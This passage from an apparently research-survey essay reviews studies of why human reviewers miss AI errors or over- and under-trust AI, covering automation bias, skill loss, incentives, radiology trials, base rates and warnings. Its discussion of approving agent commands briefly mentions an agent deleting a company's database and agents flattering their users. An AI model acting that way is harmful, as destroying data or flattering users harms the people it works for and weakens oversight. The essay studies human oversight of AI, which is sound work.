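The explanations so far assume that the reviewer's sensitivity to errors stays fixed while her threshold or attention changes. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation also erodes the operator's skill, and called this an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises, but the operator still has to take over when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply her argument to coding, saying that a developer who hands most of the work to an agent gradually loses the skill needed to recognise its mistakes, and that a beginner may never acquire it.

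In the earlier example, suppose the reviewer's sensitivity falls from 2 to 1 and she keeps the neutral threshold. She now catches about 7 of the 10 harmful actions instead of 8, and refuses about 305 harmless ones instead of 157. If she raises her threshold to get back to 157 false alarms, she catches only 5 harmful actions. An employer who looked only at the harmful actions she caught, or only at her false alarms, could easily misjudge how much skill she had lost.

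The evidence that AI has this effect on reviewers is still thin. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on loss of skill and weaker critical thinking, along with an early finding that people who wrote essays with a language model had less connectivity between brain regions. An essay writer's brain activity is weak evidence about whether a programmer can still spot a dangerous command. Researchers could test the effect directly by taking developers of equal skill, having some of them rely on agents for several months, and then asking both groups to find known errors without help.

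Reviewers can also lose track of the particular job while keeping their general skill. Human-factors researchers call this a loss of situation awareness, meaning that the operator no longer knows what state the system is in. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that a change as small as a font size took quite a bit of time because an agent had written the code. He still knew how to program, but he hadn't learned how this program worked by spending hours writing it, and a quick review at the end did not make up for that.

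### Which of this did the heuristics-and-biases programme predict?

Mosier and colleagues used the heuristics-and-biases programme to explain the cockpit errors. If people avoid mental effort, they should sometimes answer "what does the checklist recommend?" instead of "which engine is on fire?", and their errors should tend to match the machine's answer. The two-system prediction about busy reviewers also has some support. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people monitored automation less closely while busy with other tasks, though automation bias also occurs when people have only one task.

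Most of the rest of the explanation came from outside the heuristics-and-biases programme. By the 1960s, before Tversky and Kahneman's first survey, vigilance research had linked the rarity of a signal to people's thresholds for reporting it. Later studies of medical images and airport luggage established the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Readers of the heuristics-and-biases work might even have predicted the opposite, since people who neglect base rates should flag rare harms too readily. Bainbridge's argument about lost skill did not draw on the programme either.

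Two-system theory can explain, after the fact, why people lose skill. If good intuitions come from practice, as De Neys thinks, a developer who stops writing code should gradually lose the feeling that something is off, which prompts them to stop and think. A reminder to slow down would then help a developer more in the first month of using an agent than in the third year.

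## Do effort, time, pay or expertise make reviewers catch more errors?

If reviewers miss errors because they don't stop to check, anything that makes them check should help, such as more time, a bonus for right answers or enjoyment of hard thinking. If they defer because they think the AI knows better, their beliefs about the AI should matter more than how hard they think. If they can't recognise the error, they need expertise. Experimenters have varied most of these factors, but seldom one at a time.

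### A chatbot that was secretly right or wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, report three experiments in which 1,372 people each worked on seven puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. Most could choose to consult ChatGPT on the same screen. Hidden instructions, picked at random for each puzzle, made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short, confident explanation.

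In the first experiment, with 359 people in a university laboratory, those without the chatbot solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71.0 percent when it was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. These figures include puzzles on which they never consulted it. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and followed 92.7 percent of its right answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones. People who had the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77 percent on average, compared with 65 percent), though about half of its advice was wrong.

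Shaw and Nave think two-system theory is incomplete because it places all thinking inside the head. They add System 3, which is reasoning that an AI does and a person draws on. They use "cognitive offloading" for cases where a person hands over part of a problem but keeps thinking about it, as she might when using a calculator. In "cognitive surrender", she adopts the AI's answer as her own with hardly any scrutiny.

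But the experiments did not measure how carefully people checked the chatbot's answers. When someone consults the chatbot and it is wrong, Shaw and Nave count giving its answer as surrender and giving the right answer as offloading. Of these consultations, 73.2 percent ended in surrender and 19.7 percent in offloading. In the rest, people rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong. Someone who worked on the puzzle for a minute, arrived at the wrong answer of 10 cents and then saw the chatbot give the same answer would count as having surrendered.

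### What did following the chatbot cost?

The chatbot was right about half the time, so someone who copied every answer would have scored about 50 percent. People who had it got about 51 percent of the puzzles right on average, compared with 46 percent for people working alone, so following it didn't lower their accuracy overall. But they followed its wrong answers almost as often as its right ones, even though the answers are fairly easy to check.

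The chatbot's wrong answers were also the ones people tend to think of on their own, so many of those who followed it would have been wrong anyway. Faulty advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all puzzles, but people saw it on only 52.8 percent of them. If the chatbot had no effect when people didn't consult it, faulty advice lowered accuracy by about 27 points (14.3/0.528) when they did. People gave the faulty chatbot's wrong answer in about 80 of every 100 consultations, but they would have been right without it in only about 27 of those. By the same calculation, correct advice raised accuracy by about 46 points when people saw it.

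An experimenter could separate surrender from ordinary intuition by having the chatbot give a wrong answer that nobody finds tempting, such as 7 cents for the ball. If people accepted 7 cents as often as 10 cents, their own intuition could not be the reason.

In one experiment from Jones, Wong and colleagues' *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), 420 students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then got an AI assistant's advice on five of them. On the last of the five, the assistant always opposed a correct answer that the student had been very sure of (95 percent on average). When the assistant could argue its case in a conversation, 42 percent of students switched to the wrong answer. A wrong first intuition can't explain these switches, because the students had first answered correctly.

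When the assistant just stated its answer, only 17 percent of students switched. People who had stopped thinking should have accepted a bare answer about as readily as an argued one. Some of the students were apparently weighing the argument and finding it convincing, in which case encouraging them to engage with it more would not obviously have helped. (The instructions also described the bare answer as a hint from an "experimental" AI, which may have made it less persuasive.)

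These results do not require a third system. The two-system account already predicts that people will seldom check the first answer that comes to mind, and it predicts much the same when a chatbot supplies the answer. Shaw and Nave also describe cases in which an AI prompts people to think harder or gradually changes their intuitions. These cases might justify a separate system, but the experiments did not test them. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be the best choice when the AI is more accurate than the person. Their participants did not know that the chatbot had hidden instructions to make mistakes, so many may have had good reason to expect better advice than they got.

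### A time limit

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 485 people had access to a chatbot for all but one puzzle, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit cut accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 percent on the puzzle without the chatbot, and from 51.9 to 38.9 percent on the others.

This fits the idea that people under pressure think less, but those with a time limit were no more likely to follow bad advice. They followed 72.3 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 74.6 percent among people with no limit. They also followed fewer of its right answers (67.4 percent compared with 80.3 percent), perhaps because some ran out of time before entering an answer.

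The time limit most clearly changed what happened when people rejected the chatbot's wrong answer. With the limit, people found the right answer in only 6.2 percent of consultations with a faulty chatbot, about 12 percentage points less than without it. In another 13.8 percent, people did not follow the chatbot but still got the puzzle wrong, and some of them had probably run out of time. More time may therefore help people replace a wrong answer more than it helps them doubt it. If so, a time limit should be less of a problem for a programmer who only has to refuse a command than for one who has to write a better one.

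In the experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, by contrast, people with more time rejected more of the AI's wrong predictions. They had to read a list of facts about each student, which takes longer than reading a two-sentence puzzle, and the shortest time limit may not have been enough to take in the evidence against the prediction.

### Pay and feedback

The effect on how people treated bad advice was largest in the third experiment, which had 450 people. About half of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 percent for the others. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92.2 percent compared with 87.6), so they were not just more suspicious of its advice in general. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity to whether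 the chatbot was right was about 1.2, compared with about 0.3 for the others.

These people had also become much better at solving the puzzles by themselves. On the one puzzle without the chatbot, 64.2 percent of them were right, compared with 42.4 percent of the people who got neither pay nor feedback. Having the chatbot raised the second group's accuracy to 49.6 percent, but the first group scored 63.3 percent with it, no better than alone. When the chatbot was wrong, the first group did about 19 percentage points worse than they did alone, and the second group about 12 points worse. A faulty AI can therefore do more harm to good reviewers than to poor ones, because they have more right answers to give up. (The figures for working alone are less precise, since they rest on one puzzle per person.)

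Shaw and Nave did not test pay and feedback separately. Pay gives people a reason to think harder, but feedback can work without extra thinking, by showing them that the chatbot makes mistakes. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned feedback without varying pay. On the last question, an assistant that had already been wrong four times in a row persuaded 48 percent of the students who had received no feedback and 21 percent of those who had.

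But feedback had the opposite effect on students whose assistant had been right four times in a row. When the assistant was then wrong, 67 percent of them gave up their own correct answer, compared with 38 percent of those without feedback. Feedback had taught students how reliable the assistant was, which is useful on average but made them more likely to accept a reliable assistant's mistakes. A reviewer who learns that an AI is usually right also becomes easier to mislead when it is wrong.

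Pay should also work differently depending on how good the reviewer is compared with the AI. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, consider someone who can either accept an AI's answer or solve the problem herself. Let P_AI be the chance that the AI is right and P_H the chance that she would be. If a right answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β and solving the problem takes effort worth λ, she should accept the AI's answer when

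P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

Suppose she would be right 80 percent of the time, values the effort at 1 penny, and gains 10 pence by being right instead of wrong. She should then accept answers from any AI that is right at least 70 percent of the time. If the stakes are ten times higher, she should require 79 percent. But no stakes are high enough to justify overriding an AI that is more accurate than she is. If paying raters more does not make them override a strong AI more often, that may be because they are responding sensibly. (The formula leaves out the option of a quick check, which would often be better than either choice.)

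Holstein and colleagues tested bonuses for independent work by giving 180 people five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted photographs. Everyone saw an AI's answers and its confidence in them. One group earned 6 pence per right answer. A second earned 3 pence per right answer, plus 3 more if they chose to identify the photograph themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus 6 more for identifying it themselves, but only when the AI's confidence was low.

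The bonuses reduced the share of answers people accepted without trying to solve the problem, from 50.5 percent in the first group to 13.0 percent in the second and 19.9 percent in the third. But accuracy differed little, at 64.3, 63.2 and 65.3 percent. Holstein and colleagues report these accuracy differences as statistically significant, but they amount to about a tenth of a standard deviation, and groups of 60 people often differ by more than that by chance.

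Some people also collected the bonus by choosing to solve the problem and then entering the AI's answer. In the second group, people's answers matched the AI's in this way 45.4 percent of the time, compared with 17.3 percent in the first group, where it earned them nothing extra. Some of these matches must have been honest agreement, but several participants admitted entering the AI's answer for the money. Paying reviewers to disagree with an AI, or to look as if they had thought independently, may produce more of that behavior without catching more errors.

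### Saying "I don't know"

A reviewer who can't tell whether an answer is right may do best to say so. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI advice makes people less likely to admit they don't know. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in a cartoon, and let them decline to answer any question. The AI nearly always got the answers wrong. In the first two experiments, people without the AI declined 36 and 44 percent of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6 and 3 percent.

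The other three experiments also tested incentives, by paying some people 10 cents for a right answer, taking away 10 cents for a wrong one and paying nothing for declining. In the first of these, the incentive had no clear effect on how often people declined. In the next, which reminded people of the payments at every question, the incentive raised the share of questions declined from 32 to 41 percent without the AI, and from 2 to 8 percent with it. People with access to the AI also consulted it on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and answered 16 percent of the questions correctly instead of 11 percent. But people without the AI got 27 or 28 percent right, with or without the incentive. The pattern was similar when the AI's answer appeared automatically.

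Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people could not have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the AI was almost always wrong, but participants didn't know how unreliable it was. With these payments, it makes sense to answer whenever the chance of being right is above 50 percent. In the experiment that measured confidence, people who had both the AI and the incentive were 73.5 percent confident on average, so answering was reasonable given what they believed. They would have earned 4.7 cents per answer if they had been right that often, but they were right on only 17 percent of the questions and lost about 6 cents per question.

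Thinking harder could not have helped most of them, because a fact such as the colour of a cartoon turtle can't be worked out by reasoning. But among people in the same experiment who didn't have the incentive, right answers fell from 28 percent without the AI to 10 percent with it, so many people must have given up answers that they knew or could have guessed. Adding a "can't tell" button to a review form may therefore do little if the form also displays an AI's verdict.

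### Do people who enjoy thinking resist bad advice?

The need for cognition questionnaire measures how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. If people surrender to a chatbot out of mental laziness, those with high scores should follow its wrong answers less. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, high scorers got more puzzles right when the chatbot was wrong, but they also consulted it less. Among people who consulted it, high scorers were not significantly less likely to follow its wrong answers, though people who did better on a short intelligence test were. In the second experiment, neither score predicted who followed the chatbot's advice.

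With the three experiments combined, people who scored higher on either measure were less likely to surrender and more likely to offload. This follows partly from the definitions, because responses counted as offloading only if they were correct, and people with high scores are better at solving such puzzles anyway. Jones and colleagues also found that students with a high need for cognition resisted persuasion best.

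Trust in AI was a more consistent predictor. In both of the first two experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot's advice, which suggests that their beliefs about the AI mattered as well as their willingness to think. But they rated their trust after doing the puzzles, so some may have reported trusting AI because they had just relied on it.

### When does experience produce good intuition?

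Kahneman spent much of his career showing that experts' intuitions can be wrong, while the psychologist Gary Klein studied experts whose intuitions were impressively accurate. Klein found that commanders of firefighting crews usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and used it if they saw no problem. In a related study, nurses in a neonatal unit could recognise infections before blood tests detected them, though at first they couldn't explain how. In their 2009 paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein tried to work out why their views of experts were so different, and found that they mostly agreed.

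They concluded that intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough for some cues to predict what will happen, and the person has had a good opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A regular environment can still be uncertain. Good poker players, for example, lose many hands, but the best moves raise their chances of winning.

A programmer who approves an agent's commands works in a very regular environment, because the same command usually does the same thing, and he often sees the result within seconds. His sense that a command will break the project is therefore probably somewhat reliable. He has less reason to trust his sense that a command is safe, because he may never find out if it leaked a password.

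The loan officer meets the conditions less well. She could still become skilled even though repayment is only partly predictable. But to learn when to overrule the risk score, she would need to know what happened in the cases where she disagreed with it, and when she refuses applicants, she never finds out whether they would have repaid.

Rating AI answers mostly fails to meet either condition, because raters get little feedback and the cues they rely on can become unreliable whenever developers retrain the model. After 10,000 ratings, a rater will probably be faster and more confident, but not necessarily more accurate. An accountant who rates answers about tax may have excellent intuitions, but she learned them from years of preparing returns that the tax office accepted or queried. Developers who want good raters should therefore care more about what people did before they became raters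 than about how long they have been rating.

A reviewer can't tell from how sure she feels whether her intuition is good. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt he could predict how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but he still felt just as sure about each new candidate. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people were about equally confident whether the chatbot had given them a right or wrong answer.

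### Experienced readers of medical scans

Radiologists seem closer to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions, since diseases leave fairly regular signs and later tests reveal some of their mistakes. In Thomas Dratsch and colleagues' 2023 mammogram study of 27 radiologists, very experienced readers were right 46 percent of the time when the AI suggested a wrong category, compared with 25 percent for moderately experienced and 20 percent for inexperienced readers. When the AI suggested the right category, all three groups did about equally well, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would have concluded that experience made no difference.

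Everyone in that study saw the AI's suggestion, so it doesn't show how many of the difficult cases they would have got wrong without it. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) describes a smaller experiment in which nine readers judged brain scans both with and without an AI. The AI sometimes marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel). Inexperienced readers rated those scans as normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. With so few readers at each level, one unusually stubborn or suggestible person could have changed the result, but it agrees with the mammogram study.

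Teaching doctors about AI may not substitute for this kind of experience. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which wrong advice from a language model still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. It also cites evidence that knowledge gaps contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as cognitive biases do, and that training aimed only at reducing bias has had inconsistent results.

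Expertise can also fade. Sánchez reviews a study of colonoscopies done without AI, in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of examinations before their clinics began using AI routinely and in 22.4 percent afterwards. This is more direct evidence of lost skill than brain activity during essay writing, but the drop could have another cause, such as a change in the mix of patients.

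Experienced doctors can still benefit from AI. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, radiologists who used AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual method in which two radiologists read each mammogram. They also had 44 percent less reading, and cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common. The trial doesn't show that the radiologists were good at catching the AI's mistakes, because they could have accepted a large share of them and still found more cancers if the AI made few.

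In another trial that Sánchez describes, physicians diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. They scored 76 percent with it and 74 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, so these physicians would have done better by deferring to it more.

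## Can the theory say whether a reviewer will trust too much or too little?

The physicians who diagnosed written cases with GPT-4 would have scored higher if they had deferred to it more, while Shaw and Nave's participants followed about 80 percent of a chatbot's wrong answers. A long enough list of biases can explain both results. If a loan officer accepts a wrong risk score, we can blame anchoring, and if she rejects a correct one, we can blame confirmation bias in favor of her own view. To predict what she will do, we need to know which conditions lead to each error, and someone must be able to check those conditions before she sees the score.

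The anchoring experiments suggest that a reviewer's trust in the AI depends partly on whether they have already given their own answer. People who see the AI's answer first tend to move towards it, while the veterinary radiologists who had already given a diagnosis kept it in nearly all the cases where it conflicted with the AI's. Research on why people reject good algorithms suggests several other conditions that affect trust.

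### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested whether people turn against a statistical model once they have seen it err. In the first of its five studies, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and predicted how well real students had done compared with their classmates. Some first practised on 15 students, for whom they saw the model's predictions, made their own or did both, and they learned the right answer after each one. A control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's next ten predictions or their own.

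Relying on the model would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own predictions, but people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Across the five studies, 83 percent of those who saw both the model and a human make forecasts saw the model do better. Even this group chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, and the difference was statistically significant in three of the four studies that allow this comparison.

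The model missed by about 23 percentile points on average, so anyone who had expected near-perfect predictions was right to lose some confidence in it. But people's own errors were larger, and seeing them did not consistently lower people's confidence in themselves. People who were equally confident in the model and the human mostly chose the human. A lack of knowledge can't easily explain this, at least for people who had seen both sets of errors.

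Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found nearly the opposite. People without special expertise relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The tasks in *Theory of Machine* (2017), a working paper on the same research, include guessing how popular songs would be and how well romantic matches would turn out. Researchers who tried to predict the result got the direction wrong, so expert knowledge of the earlier findings was evidently not enough to predict it.

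The preference for algorithms was weaker when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, rather than another person's. Professionals who make forecasts regularly also relied on the algorithm less than other people did, which reduced their accuracy.

These two sets of findings are compatible. In the first study by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had not seen the model perform were more confident in it than in themselves, which fits the later research. People also seemed more willing to bet on the model against another participant than against themselves, though this comparison is between separate studies. A reviewer is therefore more likely to trust an AI too little if she has seen it make mistakes, has her own answer to defend, or considers herself an expert.

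Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* reports another suggested explanation, that people favour algorithms when deciding for others and avoid them when deciding for themselves. This doesn't fit the admissions experiment well, because those participants were also making predictions about strangers. People also don't seem to have a strong general preference that needs explaining. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people choosing between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings split about equally. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not.

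Experience with an AI doesn't always reduce trust, either. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, students became easier to mislead after feedback showed them that an assistant was reliable. General experience with AI may matter less. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people who had used AI before switched to its wrong suggestions 32.3 percent of the time, compared with 40.2 percent for people who hadn't. But they also switched to its right suggestions slightly less often (47.1 compared with 51.0 percent), so part of the difference was general caution.

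### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

An experiment with 227 professional radiologists shows that a reviewer can give an AI too little weight overall and still be misled by it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), the radiologists estimated the probability that chest X-rays showed certain abnormalities. They saw some X-rays alone, some with an AI's probabilities, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. Some radiologists judged the same patients with and without the AI, usually at least two weeks apart, so the researchers could measure how much the AI's prediction changed their estimates.

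For most of these conditions no test gives a definitive answer, so accuracy means agreement with the average opinion of five specialists. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their estimates moved about 18 percent closer to those predictions but became no more accurate on average. Clinical history did reduce their average error, by 4 percent.

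To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula much like the one for anchoring:

ln(odds after) = b × ln(AI's evidence) + d × ln(odds before)

Here b, like β earlier, is the weight a radiologist gives the AI's evidence, and d is the weight she gives her own. Both should be 1. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight they should have. The researchers call this automation neglect, and Kovach and colleagues found it in their participants too.

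Giving the AI too little weight would not by itself have cancelled the benefit. A radiologist who adjusts her estimate in the right direction, but not far enough, still does better than if she had not adjusted it, and any decision she changes as a result will improve. The harm came from radiologists' second mistake of treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, though both were based on the same X-ray.

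Suppose 10 percent of patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a shadow on an X-ray and puts the chance at 40 percent, while the AI puts it at 30 percent. Because the AI's figure is above the 10 percent base rate, it looks like evidence for the condition, multiplying the odds by (0.3/0.7)/(0.1/0.9), or about 3.9. With the estimated weights, the radiologist would raise her estimate to about 50 percent. But if the AI's figure is based on the same shadow, it gives her little reason to raise her estimate and perhaps some reason to lower it.

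When the AI gave a 20 to 60 percent probability that something was wrong, radiologists raised their own estimates on average, though correct use of the evidence would have lowered them. Seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists less accurate when the prediction was uncertain and more accurate when it put the probability very low, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

In the mammogram study, radiologists' accuracy fell sharply when the AI was wrong. That can be consistent with these results, because anyone who gives an AI some weight will sometimes follow it into error. But the fall was so large that those radiologists probably did give the AI more weight than the radiologists here. The AI in the mammogram study suggested a category instead of a probability, which may have made its suggestions easier to accept unchanged.

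Radiologists also differed, and 48 percent did better with the AI. Neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would benefit. Agarwal and colleagues cite a later analysis in which radiologists who judged their own accuracy better gained more. Similarly, *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites research in which people who overestimated their own performance underused an accurate AI. An employer could measure how well reviewers judge their own accuracy in advance, by asking them how many test cases they got right and comparing their answers with their scores.

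Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, given these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. If radiologists correctly combined the prediction with their own information, many more cases should go to a radiologist who does see it.

### When base rates are ignored

The shadow example depends on a base rate, which people often neglect, as they did with the sketches of engineers and lawyers. Tversky and Kahneman's best-known illustration of this neglect is about a taxi that hit someone at night. In the city, 85 percent of taxis are green and 15 percent are blue. A witness says the taxi was blue, and tests show that he identifies each colour correctly 80 percent of the time. How likely is it that the taxi was blue?

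In 100 such accidents, blue taxis would cause 15, and the witness would correctly say "blue" in 12 of them. Green taxis would cause the other 85, and he would wrongly say "blue" in 17. So when he says "blue", he is right 12 times out of 29, or 41 percent of the time. The most common answer is 80 percent, which is the witness's accuracy with no allowance for how rare blue taxis are.

Now suppose an AI gets 15 percent of its answers wrong, and a reviewer can recognise both right and wrong answers 80 percent of the time. When an answer looks wrong to her, the chance that it is wrong is again 41 percent. If she thinks the chance is 80 percent, she will reject many answers she should accept. But suppose she moves to harder questions, where the AI gets 85 percent wrong, and her skill stays the same. When an answer looks right to her, the chance that it is right is only 41 percent. If she still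 thinks the chance is 80 percent, she will accept many answers she should reject.

Neglect of base rates therefore predicts that reviewers will trust an accurate AI too little and an inaccurate one too much, so we need to know the AI's accuracy to predict which error they will make. Part of this pattern appears in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), in which people used AI advice to tell truth from lies in transcripts of a game show. When nobody told them that their AI was poor, they did worse with it than they could have done alone. But they recovered when they learned how accurate it was, so they were able to use that information.

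People also take base rates into account when they learn them by doing a task, as they did when searching for rare targets. So how a reviewer learned the error rate may matter as much as the rate itself.

### Which failures come to mind

A reviewer who doesn't know an AI's error rate may rely on availability and estimate it from the failures she can remember. In Tversky and Kahneman's classic example, more English words have R as their third letter than begin with R, but people tend to think the opposite because words are easier to search for by their first letter.

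Memory seems to be a poor guide to how often AI agents fail. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) asked 73 experienced users to describe a time when an agent had let them down, then showed them written examples of different kinds of failure. Of the people asked about an agent being too positive towards its user, 81 percent had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Across 23 kinds of failure, how often people mentioned each one unprompted was essentially uncorrelated with how many had experienced it (a correlation of −0.06). Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind, so the ranking is rough. The study also did not test whether people judge risk by what they remember, only whether doing so would mislead them.

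Reviewers who judge a failure's likelihood by how easily examples come to mind (the availability heuristic) could trust an AI too much or too little. A programmer who has just read about an agent deleting a company's database may refuse harmless deletions for weeks, yet not think to check whether the agent is flattering him about his design. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) recounts Gigerenzer's observation that many Americans drove instead of flying after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and that the net effect was more deaths. To predict a reviewer's error from availability, we would have to know which failures she has recently seen or heard about.

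### How much does a 1 percent risk weigh?

Even a reviewer who knows the error rate may not act on it as she should. Prospect theory is Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options. One part of it, probability weighting, holds that people act as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated the weight people give to a probability p of a loss as

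w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

For a 1 percent risk, the top of the fraction is 0.042 and the bottom is 1.051, so the weight is about 4 percent. A 60 percent risk gets a weight of about 52 percent. The weights measure how much a risk counts in a decision, not how likely the person believes it is. A reviewer can know that a risk is 1 percent and still treat it like 4 percent, so asking her to estimate the risk would not reveal the problem.

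This could change whether a reviewer checks. In the earlier example, a five-minute check saved 4.8 minutes on average at a 1 percent error rate, so it was not quite worth doing. If the reviewer weighs the risk as if it were 4 percent, checking will seem to save about 19 minutes, and she will check everything.

But Tversky and Kahneman estimated these weights from choices in which people read the probabilities. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) describes a large body of research in which people learned the risks by choosing repeatedly and seeing what happened. These people tended to act as if rare events were even rarer than they are. Psychologists call the difference between these two patterns of choice the description-experience gap.

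Part of the gap can arise without any bias. If an AI fails on 1 percent of its outputs, about 60 percent of reviewers who check 50 outputs will see no failures (0.99^50). If each reviewer notices only half of the failures, the figure rises to about 78 percent. These reviewers trust the AI too much because they lack information, and thinking more carefully about the outputs they have seen would not supply it.

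The remaining 40 percent have seen at least one failure, and on average they have seen failures in about 2.5 percent of outputs. If they assume that this is the AI's true failure rate, they will trust it too little. Small samples therefore leave most reviewers trusting and the rest wary, even when everyone has used the same AI for the same time. This difference shrinks as reviewers see more outputs. After 300 outputs, only about 5 percent of reviewers should have seen no failure, provided they notice every failure that occurs.

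People's reactions to a rare failure also seem to change over time. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* describes a wavy pattern, in which people become less sensitive to a rare event for a few choices after it happens. Their sensitivity then rises to a peak about 12 to 15 choices later and fades again. If reviewers behave like this, they will be most suspicious well after a failure, and an experimenter who tested them immediately could conclude that the failure had no effect.

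The description-experience gap suggests that warnings about rare failures should make reviewers more suspicious, while routine use should make them more trusting. Routine use should build trust only when failures are rare or hard to notice. In the admissions experiment, experience made people trust the model less, but that model missed by a wide margin on student after student, and people learned the right answer each time.

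### Do warnings make people distrust AI?

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) comes closest to testing the effect of a warning directly. In the study, 175 students classified images of tissue as diseased or healthy by whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI gave a recommendation for each of 60 images and was wrong on ten of them, all with the same mixture of cells. Before starting, some students read that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80 percent were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy.

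On the ten images where the AI was wrong, the three groups made errors 13, 20 and 29 percent of the time. The first two groups had the same information in different words, and the difference between them could be due to chance. The third group, who had read nothing about accuracy, made more errors on the second five of these images than on the first five, as if they were coming to trust the AI. The other groups' error rates stayed about the same.

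Yet the students without a warning knew that the AI made mistakes. Afterwards they estimated its error rate at 22 percent on average, while the other groups estimated 27 and 35 percent. The true rate was 17 percent, so the students without a warning had the most accurate estimate, but they still followed the AI's errors most. This fits the idea that people give too little weight to risks they have experienced, though an error in every six images is not rare.

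In a second experiment with 198 people, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes reduced the error rate on such images from about 30 to 17 percent. This time there was no clear sign that people without the warning became more trusting as they went on. In a third experiment, people who received a warning and used the AI still made more errors than people who worked without the AI. So the warnings reduced over-reliance but did not turn it into distrust. The task could hardly have revealed distrust, though, because people could classify most of the images correctly whatever the AI recommended.

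Other evidence on descriptions fits the prediction less well. In *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*, Chen, Mishler and colleagues (2018) gave people an automated aid for spotting fraudulent emails. Feedback brought people's behaviour and stated trust closer to the aid's real reliability, while a description of its reliability raised only their stated trust. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of incidents involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review.

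Most of the evidence that routine use builds trust comes from studies that did not vary routine use. Mittal and colleagues found that people who had experienced a kind of failure rated it 0.6 points less serious, on a five-point scale, than people who thought it plausible but had not experienced it. They were also more willing to keep delegating, by about 0.9 points. The researchers compare this to the description-experience gap, but there could be other explanations. People who delegate a lot will encounter more failures, and those whose agent did real damage may have stopped using it. People who have experienced a failure may also have learned how to fix it, in which case they are right to worry less.

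*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists who used an AI in ordinary practice to look for blood clots in the lungs. Their disagreement with it fell sharply at first and then levelled off. They may have learned where the AI was reliable, or they may have stopped checking. To tell which, researchers would have to look separately at the cases where the AI was wrong.

An experiment could test the prediction by telling half of a group of reviewers that 1 percent of an agent's requests are harmful, and having the other half learn the rate by judging 100 requests with feedback. Exactly one of those requests should be harmful, so that the sample matches the stated rate. If the reviewers who learned from practice then approve more harmful requests than those who read the figure, a lack of information can't be the reason. With an agent whose requests are harmful 20 percent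 of the time, that difference should shrink or reverse, because reviewers would see frequent failures during practice. If practice made people equally trusting at both rates, the description-experience gap would be the wrong explanation.

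## Do the predictions hold when the AI knows more than its reviewer?

In many of the experiments described so far, participants already knew enough to catch the AI's mistakes. But a rater who has never studied tax can miss an error in a tax answer even after an hour of sound reasoning.

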